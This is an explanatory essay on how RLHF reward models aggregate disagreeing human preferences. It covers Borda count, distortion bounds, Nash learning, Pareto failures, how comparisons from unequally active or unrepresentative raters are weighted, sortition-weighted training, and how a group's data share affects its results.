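If disagreement is symmetric, meaning that people's utilities are spread the same way above and below the average, option A wins most comparisons with option B exactly when A's average utility is higher. Suppose the two averages are equal. Under symmetry, gains and losses of each size are equally common, and a person who gains some amount from A chooses it as often as a person who loses that amount rejects it, so A wins half of all comparisons. A's share rises above half if we raise everyone's utility for A, and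 falls below half if we lower it.

Symmetry holds for the normally distributed tastes that economists often assume. It fails in the example with 70% and 30%, where many people gain a little and a few lose a lot. The sign estimator makes the same mistake there as the standard fit, because with only two responses, both methods pick the one that wins more than half the comparisons.

The standard fit and the sign estimator can differ when one reward function has to cover many pairs. In one of Aouad and colleagues' examples, half the users value a first feature at 2 and a second at −1, and the other half value them at 0 and 1. The averages are 1 and 0, and users' values are spread symmetrically around them. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the standard fit still rewards the second feature, at about 0.23 times the rate of the first, because the users who dislike it have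 stronger preferences overall and so get less weight. With enough data, the sign estimator gives the second feature no reward.

To test the sign estimator on more realistic disagreement, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to another in 43,834 pairs from a public dataset. The researchers fitted a set of weights to each persona and treated the average of those weights as the truth. The angle between the estimated weights and that average was 63 degrees for the standard fit and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The standard fit ranked about 12% of pairs differently from average utility, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas, these figures rose to 18% and 11%.

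The sign estimator did better even though the data weren't guaranteed to be symmetric. But the standard fit was also correct about 88% of the time, so its large angular error exaggerates the practical problem. The "true" utilities come from a Bradley-Terry fit to a language model's guesses, so the test cannot show whether either method tracks how satisfied real people would be.

### Ranking by average win rate

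Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if a reward model can give every response any score, it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted reward model gives a higher score to a response with a higher average win rate. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero. This requires the win rate that the model predicts for each response, averaged over its opponents, to equal the response's actual average win rate. The predicted average is the same increasing function of score for every response, so the result follows. The matching condition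 appeared in Zermelo's work before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how this differs from average utility. Three groups of equal size judge summaries of different lengths. One loves long summaries, one loves short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. For simplicity, suppose people always choose the summary they like better and split ties evenly.

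| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.42 |

The medium summary beats each of the others by two groups to one, so it gets the highest reward, although it has the lowest average utility. If people choose with Bradley-Terry noise instead, it still comes first, but only by 0.503 to 0.498.

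Siththaranjan and colleagues note that when each person chooses without noise, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's individual rankings. The pooled fit is then still a sum weighted by data share, but it uses each person's ranking of a response instead of their utility. In the table, group 2 prefers short to medium by 3 units and group 3 prefers medium to short by 1, but each preference counts as a difference of one place.

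Ranks have the advantage of not requiring us to compare the strength of different people's feelings. They also limit the influence of anyone with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous to cater to. But ranks also hide serious needs. The same researchers imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid program for low-income students. The pooled reward steers the chatbot away from the subject, which spares most users a small annoyance but deprives a few of information they need to afford college. People can also gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

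A response's Borda count, unlike its average utility, also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups judge three responses with average utilities of 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison, the second response correctly gets the highest reward. At 4%, the first gets the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed. The researchers also estimated group utilities for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They found that changing the sampling could change the Borda ranking of the answers for 306 questions, including the top answer for 136 of them.

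Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so these sampling effects can be hard to avoid. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to a response when the sample contains many others like it, but the developer must decide when two responses count as similar. The outcome of pooling therefore depends on the mix of responses in the data as well as the mix of people.

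### Averaging, then maximizing

Reward fitting is only half of RLHF. Training against the reward usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is the language model before this step. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to

reference probability × e^(b × reward)

where b is larger when the penalty is weaker. Take the option with a pooled win rate of 0.517 and a reward lead of 0.07, and suppose the reference model gives the option and the default equally often. At b = 1, the trained model gives the option 52% of the time, in line with its win rate. At b = 10 this rises to about two thirds, and at b = 100 to 99.9%. A nearly even split in the data becomes an almost certain outcome.

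Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF with no penalty puts all the probability on the response with the highest Borda count. Direct preference optimization does the same in their analysis. Even if the reward model weighted each group by its share of the data, users of the finished model see only that one response.

This second step is, by itself, consistent with utilitarianism. Suppose 60% of users gain 2 from response A and 40% lose 2. Average utility is 0.4, so a utilitarian planner who must use one policy for everyone would always give A, and the minority would get nothing it wants. RLHF with a weak penalty does the same. Maximizing any weighted sum of utilities over two responses means always choosing one of them unless they tie, so objecting to this outcome means objecting to maximizing a weighted sum. A utilitarian would object to the first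 step of RLHF because it can favor the response with lower average utility, an error that the second step makes more consequential.

Developers sometimes take a majority vote among raters on each pair before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. Taking the vote also discards the size of each majority. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) still finds that the Copeland rule preserves average utility well compared with other rules that pick a single winner without randomizing.

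### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half of what was possible. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person's chance of choosing x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(x) − u(y))))

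The parameter β sets how consistently people choose. Each comparison comes from a random user, and the number of comparisons is unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can avoid some loss. Suppose β is 5 and about 20% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 80% give the special response 0 and all others 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response and the majority rejects it only 62% of the time, so it wins about half of its comparisons. The other responses also win half of their comparisons with each other, because every user is indifferent between them. The data therefore look like fair coin tosses, whichever response is special. Yet the special response has an average utility of about 0.20, and the others about 0.08. With many responses, no method can do better than picking at random,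 which will usually lose about 60% of the achievable utility.

A second comparison from the same person could help, because the people who choose the special response once are likely to choose it again. Gölz and colleagues show, however, that many standard rules, including those behind RLHF, cannot beat the same limit even with more comparisons per person. That limit is

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

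At β = 5, the ratio of the choice curve's slope at zero to its average slope between 0 and β is 2.53. A unit of utility spread over many small preferences can therefore affect choices up to 2.53 times as much as a unit concentrated in one strong preference. If choice probabilities rose linearly with utility, the ratio would be 1, and win rates would identify the response with the highest average utility.

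Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF with no penalty for leaving the reference model has distortion of at most the square of this limit. They also prove that its distortion is higher than the limit whenever there are at least three responses, and is at least about β when β is large.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
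| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When even the strongest preferences are weak, RLHF is guaranteed to come close to the highest possible average satisfaction. The guarantee is much weaker when people almost always choose the option they prefer. These results describe worst cases that rely on the flat parts of the curve relating preference strength to choice probability, and they do not predict the typical loss in satisfaction.

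### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion exactly. It uses no reward model and treats training as a game between two language models. Each model gives a response and is scored by how often people would prefer that response to the other model's. The method looks for an equilibrium, where neither model can raise its score by changing how it responds. A model in equilibrium wins, on average, at least half the time against every permitted opponent.

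Those opponents include the model with the highest average utility, even though nobody knows which model that is. The equilibrium model wins at least half its comparisons with that opponent, so the shape of the choice curve limits how far its average utility can fall behind. The proof of the RLHF bound uses this step twice, first to compare the winner with the sampled alternatives and then to compare those alternatives with the best response, so its bound is the square of the equilibrium model's.

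Without a penalty for departing from a reference model, Nash learning always gives the response that beats every other by majority, if there is one. It would therefore choose the harmful option with the 0.517 win rate, just as RLHF does. Its advantage appears with three or more responses. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, Nash learning mixes the three, whereas a method that gives each response a single reward score must rank them or treat them as tied.

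The gap between Nash learning and RLHF widens when the trained model must stay close to the reference model. The guarantee for Nash learning stays the same, but Gölz and colleagues construct cases where the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β. In these cases, nearly all comparisons are between a response a or b and a third response, c, which the reference model almost never gives. The reward model scores a and b by how they do against c and ranks them in the wrong order. To stay close to the reference model, the trained model must also avoid c, so it chooses between a and b and picks the one with far lower average utility.

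*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that when RLHF limits the size of rewards, exponential distortion arises if the compared responses come from a very different distribution than the reference model's responses. If the distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. If they differ, it grows with β times a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between them. Diverse preferences alone therefore do not cause exponential distortion. Developers can avoid it by collecting comparisons of the reference model's own responses, but may still face it if they reuse comparisons of another model's responses.

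### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

A reward model can also fail Pareto optimality, a much weaker test than maximizing average utility. The test here requires that if every user prefers one response to another, the preferred one gets the higher reward. Borda count passes, so a reward model that can give each response any score does too. But real reward models compute scores from features, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward function fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss can fail the test.

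This example is based on their proof. Each response has two features. For 70% of users, a unit of the first feature is worth 1 and a unit of the second is worth 3. For the other 30%, a unit of the first is worth −1 and a unit of the second is worth 0. The data consist of comparisons among three responses and a close variant of each. Response a has features (2, 1), b has (1, 1), and c has (0, 0). People always choose what they prefer, so the majority ranks a above b above c, and the minority ranks them in reverse.

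Every comparison between the three splits 70 to 30. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when their rewards are evenly spaced, which puts a weight of about 0.58 on the first feature and almost none on the second. Suppose the variant of c has features (−0.01, 0.005). Everyone prefers it to c, since the majority gains 0.005 and the minority gains 0.01. But the fitted reward ranks it below c because it has less of the first feature. The unanimous preference has little effect on the fit because the two responses are so similar and the weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

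This failure rules out a utilitarian interpretation of the fitted reward. If everyone prefers one response, every weighted sum of utilities with positive weights is higher for that response, so no such weights can justify this ranking. By contrast, Hu and Chen could find welfare weights to justify any classifier's allocation. However, the loss of utility in the example is tiny, and Halpern and colleagues note that perfect agreement is unlikely in practice.

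Ge and colleagues prove that a broad class of convex losses fails Pareto optimality. The same losses also fail pairwise majority consistency. This property requires the fitted reward function to agree with the majority on every pair, if some reward function in the class can do so. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work extends the failure of Pareto optimality to richer classes of reward function. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) examines how to restore such properties.

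Penalizing disagreement with the majority on each pair, instead of with each voter, restores majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues show that no rule using only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards are linear. They propose a different rule that satisfies both requirements. Starting from the top, it gives each position to the remaining response that beats the most others, as long as a linear reward can still produce the ranking and the ranking respects every unanimous preference. They present the rule as a theoretical benchmark and do not claim that it trains better language models.

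### When the utilitarian reading survives

Pooling causes no distortion if all users have the same utilities and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, because the fitted reward recovers those utilities up to a constant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward can also rank responses by average utility when users disagree. This holds, except for some unusual distributions, if the reward model can assign any score to each response and users' deviations from the average are independent between responses and equally spread for every response. The deviations are not equally spread when some responses divide users more than others do.

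The fitted reward also stays close to average utility when preferences are weak, because the choice curve is nearly straight around zero. If we divide the utilities in the first example by ten, 70% of users gain 0.1 and 30% lose 0.4. The pooled win rate is then 0.488 and the fitted reward is −0.048, close to the average utility of −0.05. The ratio of gains to losses is the same as before, but the option now loses under the fitted reward.

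Symmetric disagreement is enough for the sign estimator, and for any method when there are only two responses to compare. For the standard fit over many responses, Aouad and colleagues give a stricter sufficient condition, which they describe as quite stringent. If we split each user's preferences into a part along the average direction and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part must be symmetric around zero among users with the same part along the average direction.

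In one of the Pew surveys, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for groups with different political leanings and found that the answer with the highest Borda count did not have the highest average utility. They also relabeled a public dataset of chatbot responses to simulate three types of raters, who preferred short, medium-length and long text. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%, but the developer would need to know each rater's type and collect a judgment from every type on each pair. When labels are anonymous, even a model that recovers an average of people's utilities weights each person by the number of comparisons they supply.

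## Does a group's share of preference data match its number of people?

In the preference datasets whose raters are publicly documented, a group's share of the comparisons rarely matches its share of the people concerned. Its share of the comparisons depends on how many of its members a developer recruits and how many comparisons each one makes. The standard loss does not correct for either factor, although simple changes to the weights would correct for both.

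### What the average counts

Suppose rater i makes N_i of the N comparisons in a dataset, and L_i is the average loss on that rater's comparisons. The average over all comparisons is then

sum over raters of (N_i / N) × L_i

Each rater thus counts in proportion to N_i. Dividing the loss on each comparison by N_i gives every rater the same weight.

The mix of raters may still not match the mix of users. Suppose 80 raters from a majority make 45 comparisons each, and 20 raters from a minority make 20 each. The minority is then 20% of the raters and makes 10% of the comparisons. If the minority is 30% of the users, the developer also needs to multiply each rater's weight by their group's share of the users divided by its share of the raters, which is 1.5 for minority raters and 0.875 for majority raters.

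The weights can change which response wins. Suppose majority raters choose response A over response B 60% of the time, and minority raters choose it 10% of the time.

| What counts equally | Minority's weight | Pooled win rate of A | Reward lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Each rater | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Each user | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

For any given reward model, the average over comparisons exceeds the average over raters by

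covariance of N_i and L_i across raters / average N_i

If the most active raters have the same tastes as everyone else, this gap is close to zero in a large pool, so their extra comparisons do no harm. In a pool of a few dozen people, the most active raters may have unusual tastes by chance.

Weighting raters equally, by dividing by N_i, also has the drawback of giving noisy estimates as much influence as precise ones. The standard error of a person's win rate is at most about 3 percentage points with 240 comparisons, but it can reach 16 with only 10.

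N_i depends partly on how the developer processes the data. If a rater scores four responses, the developer can form all six possible pairs, or only the three that compare the favorite with each of the others. If the developer uses all six, a rater who gives two responses the same score supplies one fewer pair, so people who see fewer differences get less weight.

Some training steps average the loss over tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, the model learns to reproduce responses that people chose or wrote. If one person's responses are 400 tokens long and another's are 100, the first person counts four times as much for the same number of responses. Averaging within each response first removes this difference.

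### Who the raters are

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and companies keep most of the details private. The public evidence comes from research datasets and a few accounts by laboratories. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three datasets, including its own, Community Alignment. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a fourth, MultiPref.

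| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 41,844 | 184 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 |

In PRISM and Community Alignment, one comparison can be a choice among up to four responses.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so the raters' own views shaped the model directly. The raters included a group of about 30 "select" workers, and those from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, made 80% to 85% of that group's weekly comparisons.

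Anthropic also paid people to provoke harmful responses from its models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about 50 of roughly 300 US workers produced about 80% of these attacks, an average of about 20 times as many per person as the rest. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so those with more time to work supplied more of the data. The study's main results did not change significantly when the researchers controlled for the most active workers, but those workers would still have most of the weight in a reward model fitted to such data.

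Newer datasets draw on more people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries and asked each for six conversations, so that each person contributed a fairly similar amount. They matched their UK and US samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and aimed for similar numbers from each of the world's other regions. The sample still skews White, Western and educated, and it includes only English speakers. The two national samples add to the Western skew, and similar numbers from each region would not weight people equally, because regions differ in population.

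For Community Alignment, Meta hired raters in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. India supplied 33% of them but has about two thirds of the five countries' combined population. Italy supplied 15% and has about 3%. The median rater completed 26 conversations, and the most active completed 249.

Zhang and colleagues wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI but fell short. They explain that people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and that everyone had to know some English, even to judge responses in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English. Of the Indian raters, 69% were men, 74% were under 35 and 4% were 55 or older. In France, half the raters had at least some graduate education, and fewer than 7% had no education beyond secondary school.

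The researchers also selected a subset of 2,215 raters with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity, but this hardly changed the mix of education. In the US subset, 41% had at least some graduate education, about the same as in the full US sample. MultiPref overrepresents people with graduate degrees by design, because two of its four judgments on each pair come from people with such a degree in the relevant field.

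To see whether the choice of raters matters, Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation with their US sample. They drew groups of raters, let each group pick the language model it rated highest on average, and measured how much other people in the sample liked that model. Models picked by groups of men tended to be less popular with the whole sample than models picked by mixed groups of the same size. Models picked by small groups were also less popular than those picked by large groups.

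Surprisingly, a representative group does not guarantee the best average outcome. Groups of 100 white raters tended to pick models with higher average ratings across the whole sample than representative groups of 100 did, although non-white people fared worse. This can happen only because 100 people are a small sample. If everyone's ratings counted, the model picked would have the highest average rating by definition.

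### Choosing raters by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, correct for both volume and recruitment. Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do. The pool was the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons, and the target population was US adults. Quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of US adults, so a category with 20% of adults needed between 18% and 22% of the seats. The answers "other" and "prefer not to say" had no quotas. The largest panel the pool could fill under these rules had 145 members.

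Many panels satisfy the quotas, so the researchers used an algorithm that assigns each panel a probability. The algorithm first makes the lowest chance of selection among raters as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters who match on all seven traits get the same chance. Rater i's chance of selection is denoted π_i.

The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons, weighting each member equally. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone's comparisons and weights each of rater i's comparisons by π_i / N_i.

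A short calculation links the two. For a panel of k people, the Hard Panel objective is

(1/k) × sum over panel members of L_i

Rater i is on the panel with probability π_i, so the average of this objective over the whole lottery is

(1/k) × sum over all raters of π_i × L_i

The chances π_i add up to k because every panel has k members. The second expression is therefore a weighted average of the raters' losses, and it equals the Soft Panel objective.

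With a quota on one trait, this gives the same correction as the population factor in the earlier example. A panel of 40 would have 28 of the 80 majority raters and 12 of the 20 minority raters. A majority rater's chance of being selected is then 0.35 and a minority rater's is 0.6, the same ratio as the population factors of 0.875 and 1.5. With seven traits, the quotas fix each trait's share separately but not the combinations, so a panel could have the right number of older people and of women but too few older women.

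#### Results

The researchers used direct preference optimization to train models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models. They compared five versions of each: the base model without this training, one trained on the full pool, one trained on PRISM's own US sample of 230 raters, and the two panel versions.

The test used 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, which gave 15,000 rankings. The table shows how many of the other four models each model beat, on average.

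| Training data | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The order is the same at every size, and the gap between the Soft Panel and the full pool grows from 0.04 to 0.08. At 8 billion parameters, GPT-5.2 ranked the Soft Panel model above the full-pool model 52% of the time. The Hard Panel model beat the full-pool model 62% of the time and the model trained on PRISM's US sample 58% of the time.

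#### Why the Hard Panel may have won

Sana and colleagues attribute the gains to representativeness. That is a plausible explanation for the small gain from the Soft Panel, which reweights the same comparisons as the full pool. It does not explain why the Hard Panel did so much better than the Soft Panel, because the two have the same objective on average.

The amount of data may be part of the reason. The Hard Panel supplied 5,737 pairs of responses and the full pool 57,750, but every model received the same number of training updates, so training went through the Hard Panel's pairs about 20 times and the full pool's pairs twice. The researchers also tried stopping the Hard Panel and US-sample runs early, so that all the models' parameters changed by about the same amount. The order stayed the same and the gaps narrowed slightly, but training still went through the Hard Panel's pairs about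 12 times. The comparison does not include a model trained on 145 raters picked without quotas, which would help separate the effect of representativeness from the effect of a small dataset. It also uses only one panel from the lottery, so the result may partly reflect who happened to be on it.

The panel matched US adults on the chosen traits, but only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from its UK study. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the ranking depends on how one model interprets the principles.

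The full-pool model used a plain average over comparisons, so the gap between it and the Soft Panel reflects both dividing by N_i and weighting by π_i. Dividing by N_i probably has a small effect here because PRISM asked everyone for the same number of conversations. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about pools where a few people make most of the comparisons.

### Duplicate and missing responses

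The number of similar responses that people judge can also affect how much influence a preference has. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 55%. The average win rates are 0.55 for B, 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. Now add a near-copy of B that splits its comparisons with B evenly. A beats both B and the copy 60% of the time, so its average rises to 0.55, while B's falls to 0.533. A now ranks first because everyone's choice between A and B counts twice.

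Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward fitting has this weakness even when the data contains enough comparisons to show the true win rate for every pair. To fix this, they weight each response by the fraction of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

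In one of their examples, three responses lie at three corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth response, added close to the third, takes most of the third's weight. Those two then have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the first two fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The researchers prove that adding a close enough copy of a response barely changes the fitted rewards, as long as people judge similar responses similarly.

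Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions of romance got the highest reward at first, but descriptions of art overtook them after the researchers added near-copies. With the new weights, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers designed this example to show the problem, and they do not claim to know how common it is. Their method also requires the developer to define the set of possible responses, and it does not correct for unequal numbers of comparisons per rater.

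Missing responses cause the opposite problem, because people can't choose a response they aren't shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and found wide disagreement over the values people wanted in chatbot responses. The 21 language models they tested mostly gave secular responses that emphasized self-expression. When a model generated four responses to a prompt in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values, such as religion and family ties, only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

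The researchers then trained Llama models on PRISM's prompts, using a language model to simulate a rater who always prefers the more traditional response. After training with PRISM's original responses, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the more traditional response in 56% of comparisons with the model before training. With the more diverse responses, it did so in 81%. Even a rater with full weight may therefore have little effect if the responses to choose from are too similar.

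### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers often remove raters who seem careless, which sets those raters' weights to zero. The Community Alignment project removed more than 350 people for reasons such as failing attention tests or writing poor explanations of their choices. Removing these raters makes sense if a careless answer reveals nothing about what the person wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers are of this kind. For example, one PRISM rater gave the same reply to the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

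But filtering can also change which views the data represents. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points higher, on average, than the other half. Removing the less consistent half therefore makes the pooled judgment stricter.

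The paper reports that, in simulations with five raters per prompt, filtering flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The details suggest that removing inconsistent raters has a smaller effect. Compared with using all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only consistent raters voted and for 11 when only inconsistent raters voted. The total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, whereas 17 alone is 18.6% of about 91. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

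The measure may also penalize people for making distinctions. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, and someone who rates a mild one 10 and a serious one 90 looks less consistent than someone who rates both 90. Pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning provide better evidence of unreliable answers. In about 17% of these cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

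Demographic quotas would probably not reveal the shift toward stricter judgments. Age, gender, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the raters left after filtering could have the same demographic mix but different views. A developer can reduce the problem by discarding unreliable answers instead of people. If the developer then divides each rater's total by the number of that rater's remaining answers, everyone with at least one usable answer still counts once.

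### Does each person count once?

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill attributes to Jeremy Bentham the rule "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". A plain average over comparisons breaks this rule whenever some raters make more comparisons than others. It weights people by how much rating they did for the developer, but under Bentham's rule, having more time to rate doesn't make someone's interests matter more.

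If raters are treated as a sample of users rather than as voters, a few hundred people can represent millions, and raters don't need to count equally as long as the weighted sample has the same preferences as the population. The plain average meets this condition only if the developer recruits a representative group and the number of comparisons each person makes is unrelated to their preferences. The documented pools are not representative, and developers of commercial models rarely publish enough to check either requirement.

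Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights but requires a positive weight for everyone. It therefore supports calling the plain average utilitarian, in a looser sense, only if the average gives everyone some weight. A Hindi speaker who knows no English could not become a rater for Community Alignment, and has no weight if no rater shares their preferences.

Dividing by N_i and adjusting for recruitment would bring the weights much closer to Bentham's rule, at least for the population that the developer chooses. Sana and colleagues chose US adults and Zhang and colleagues chose users of generative AI, while Bentham's rule covers everyone whom the model affects. Even with these adjustments, people would count equally only in the reward model's loss, which discounts strong preferences. The usual average over comparisons doesn't count people equally even in the loss, so it is at most a weighted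 utilitarian sum, with weights that depend on who was available to work and for how long.

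## When does a small share of the data give a group worse results?

A small share of the data gives a group worse results when one model has to compromise between groups that need different outputs, or when the group has too few examples for the model to learn what is particular to that group. Otherwise, a group that supplies very little data can do as well as everyone else.

### Weight and information

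In the running example with squared loss, the majority wants the value 0, the minority wants 1, and data shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give θ = 0.1. Collecting a hundred times as much data in the same proportions would still give θ = 0.1. The minority does badly because its losses have little weight in the objective, and that weight depends only on its share of the data.

Now suppose the developer can fit a separate value for each group, and the labels contain random errors with a variance of 0.5. The best estimate for each group is the average of its labels, which has an expected squared error of 0.5 / n_g, where n_g is the number of examples from group g. With 10 minority examples and 90 majority examples, the error is 0.05 for the minority and about 0.006 for the majority. A hundred times as much data would divide both errors by 100. Fitting one group well no longer makes the fit worse for the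 other, and the minority does worse only because the developer has less information about it.

A group's data share therefore has a weighting effect, which depends on proportions, and an information effect, which depends on counts. The two effects need different remedies. Counting each minority loss nine times would move the shared θ from 0.1 to 0.5, but it would not reduce the error of 0.05, because nine copies of ten labels have the same average as the ten labels.

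### How much data should a minority supply?

Rolf and colleagues describe the information effect with a scaling model. If group g supplies n_g of the n training examples, its risk is approximately

R_g = σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

Only the group's own examples reduce the first term, while examples from any group reduce the second. The floor δ_g remains however much data the developer collects. If each group has its own model, τ_g is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the right answer, and the model reflects this, σ_g is zero and the group's share does not matter. A linear model with common slopes and a separate intercept for each group has both terms, because all the data help to estimate the slopes but only a group's own data help to estimate its intercept.

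Suppose a utilitarian planner can afford n examples and wants the lowest average risk in the population. Changing the split between groups affects only the first term, so the planner minimizes

sum over groups of γ_g × σ_g² / (α_g × n)^p

At the best split, moving a few examples from one group to another brings no gain. The derivative with respect to α_g must then be the same for every group, which means that γ_g × σ_g² / α_g^(p+1) is the same for every group. The best data shares are therefore proportional to

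(γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

If σ_g is equal for all groups, each group's share of the data should be proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1)). With p = 1, this is the square root of the group's population share. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, the square roots are 0.316 for the minority and 0.949 for the majority, so the minority should supply 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949) ≈ 25% of the data.

The table gives the first term of the risk for three splits, in units of σ² / n.

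| Minority's data share | Minority's error | Majority's error | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Sampling by head count and sampling equal numbers give the same population average, and the 25% split lowers it by a fifth because of diminishing returns. Under head-count sampling, one more minority example lowers the average nine times as much as one more majority example, even though the minority has only a tenth of the weight in that average.

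This planner still counts every person equally. Plain ERM on the new sample would give the minority a weight of 0.25, so the planner would multiply each minority loss by 0.4 and each majority loss by 1.2 to restore the population shares.

The 25% figure depends on p and σ². It falls to 19% at p = 0.5 and to 12% at p = 0.1. If σ² differs between the groups, the group with the larger value should supply more of the data than it would if the values were equal. With p = 1, the 10% minority should supply less than its population share only if its σ² is less than a ninth of the majority's.

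### What happened when researchers varied the shares

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas in 2021 on five datasets. They kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the split between two groups, from all of one to all of the other. In one task, models classified pictures as showing something that moves by air or by land. Animals made up 10% of the population and vehicles the rest. Average error rose sharply when animals supplied less than 10% of the training images or more than 80%. With photographs of skin lesions, average error rose when patients aged 55 or over supplied less than 20% of the training images.

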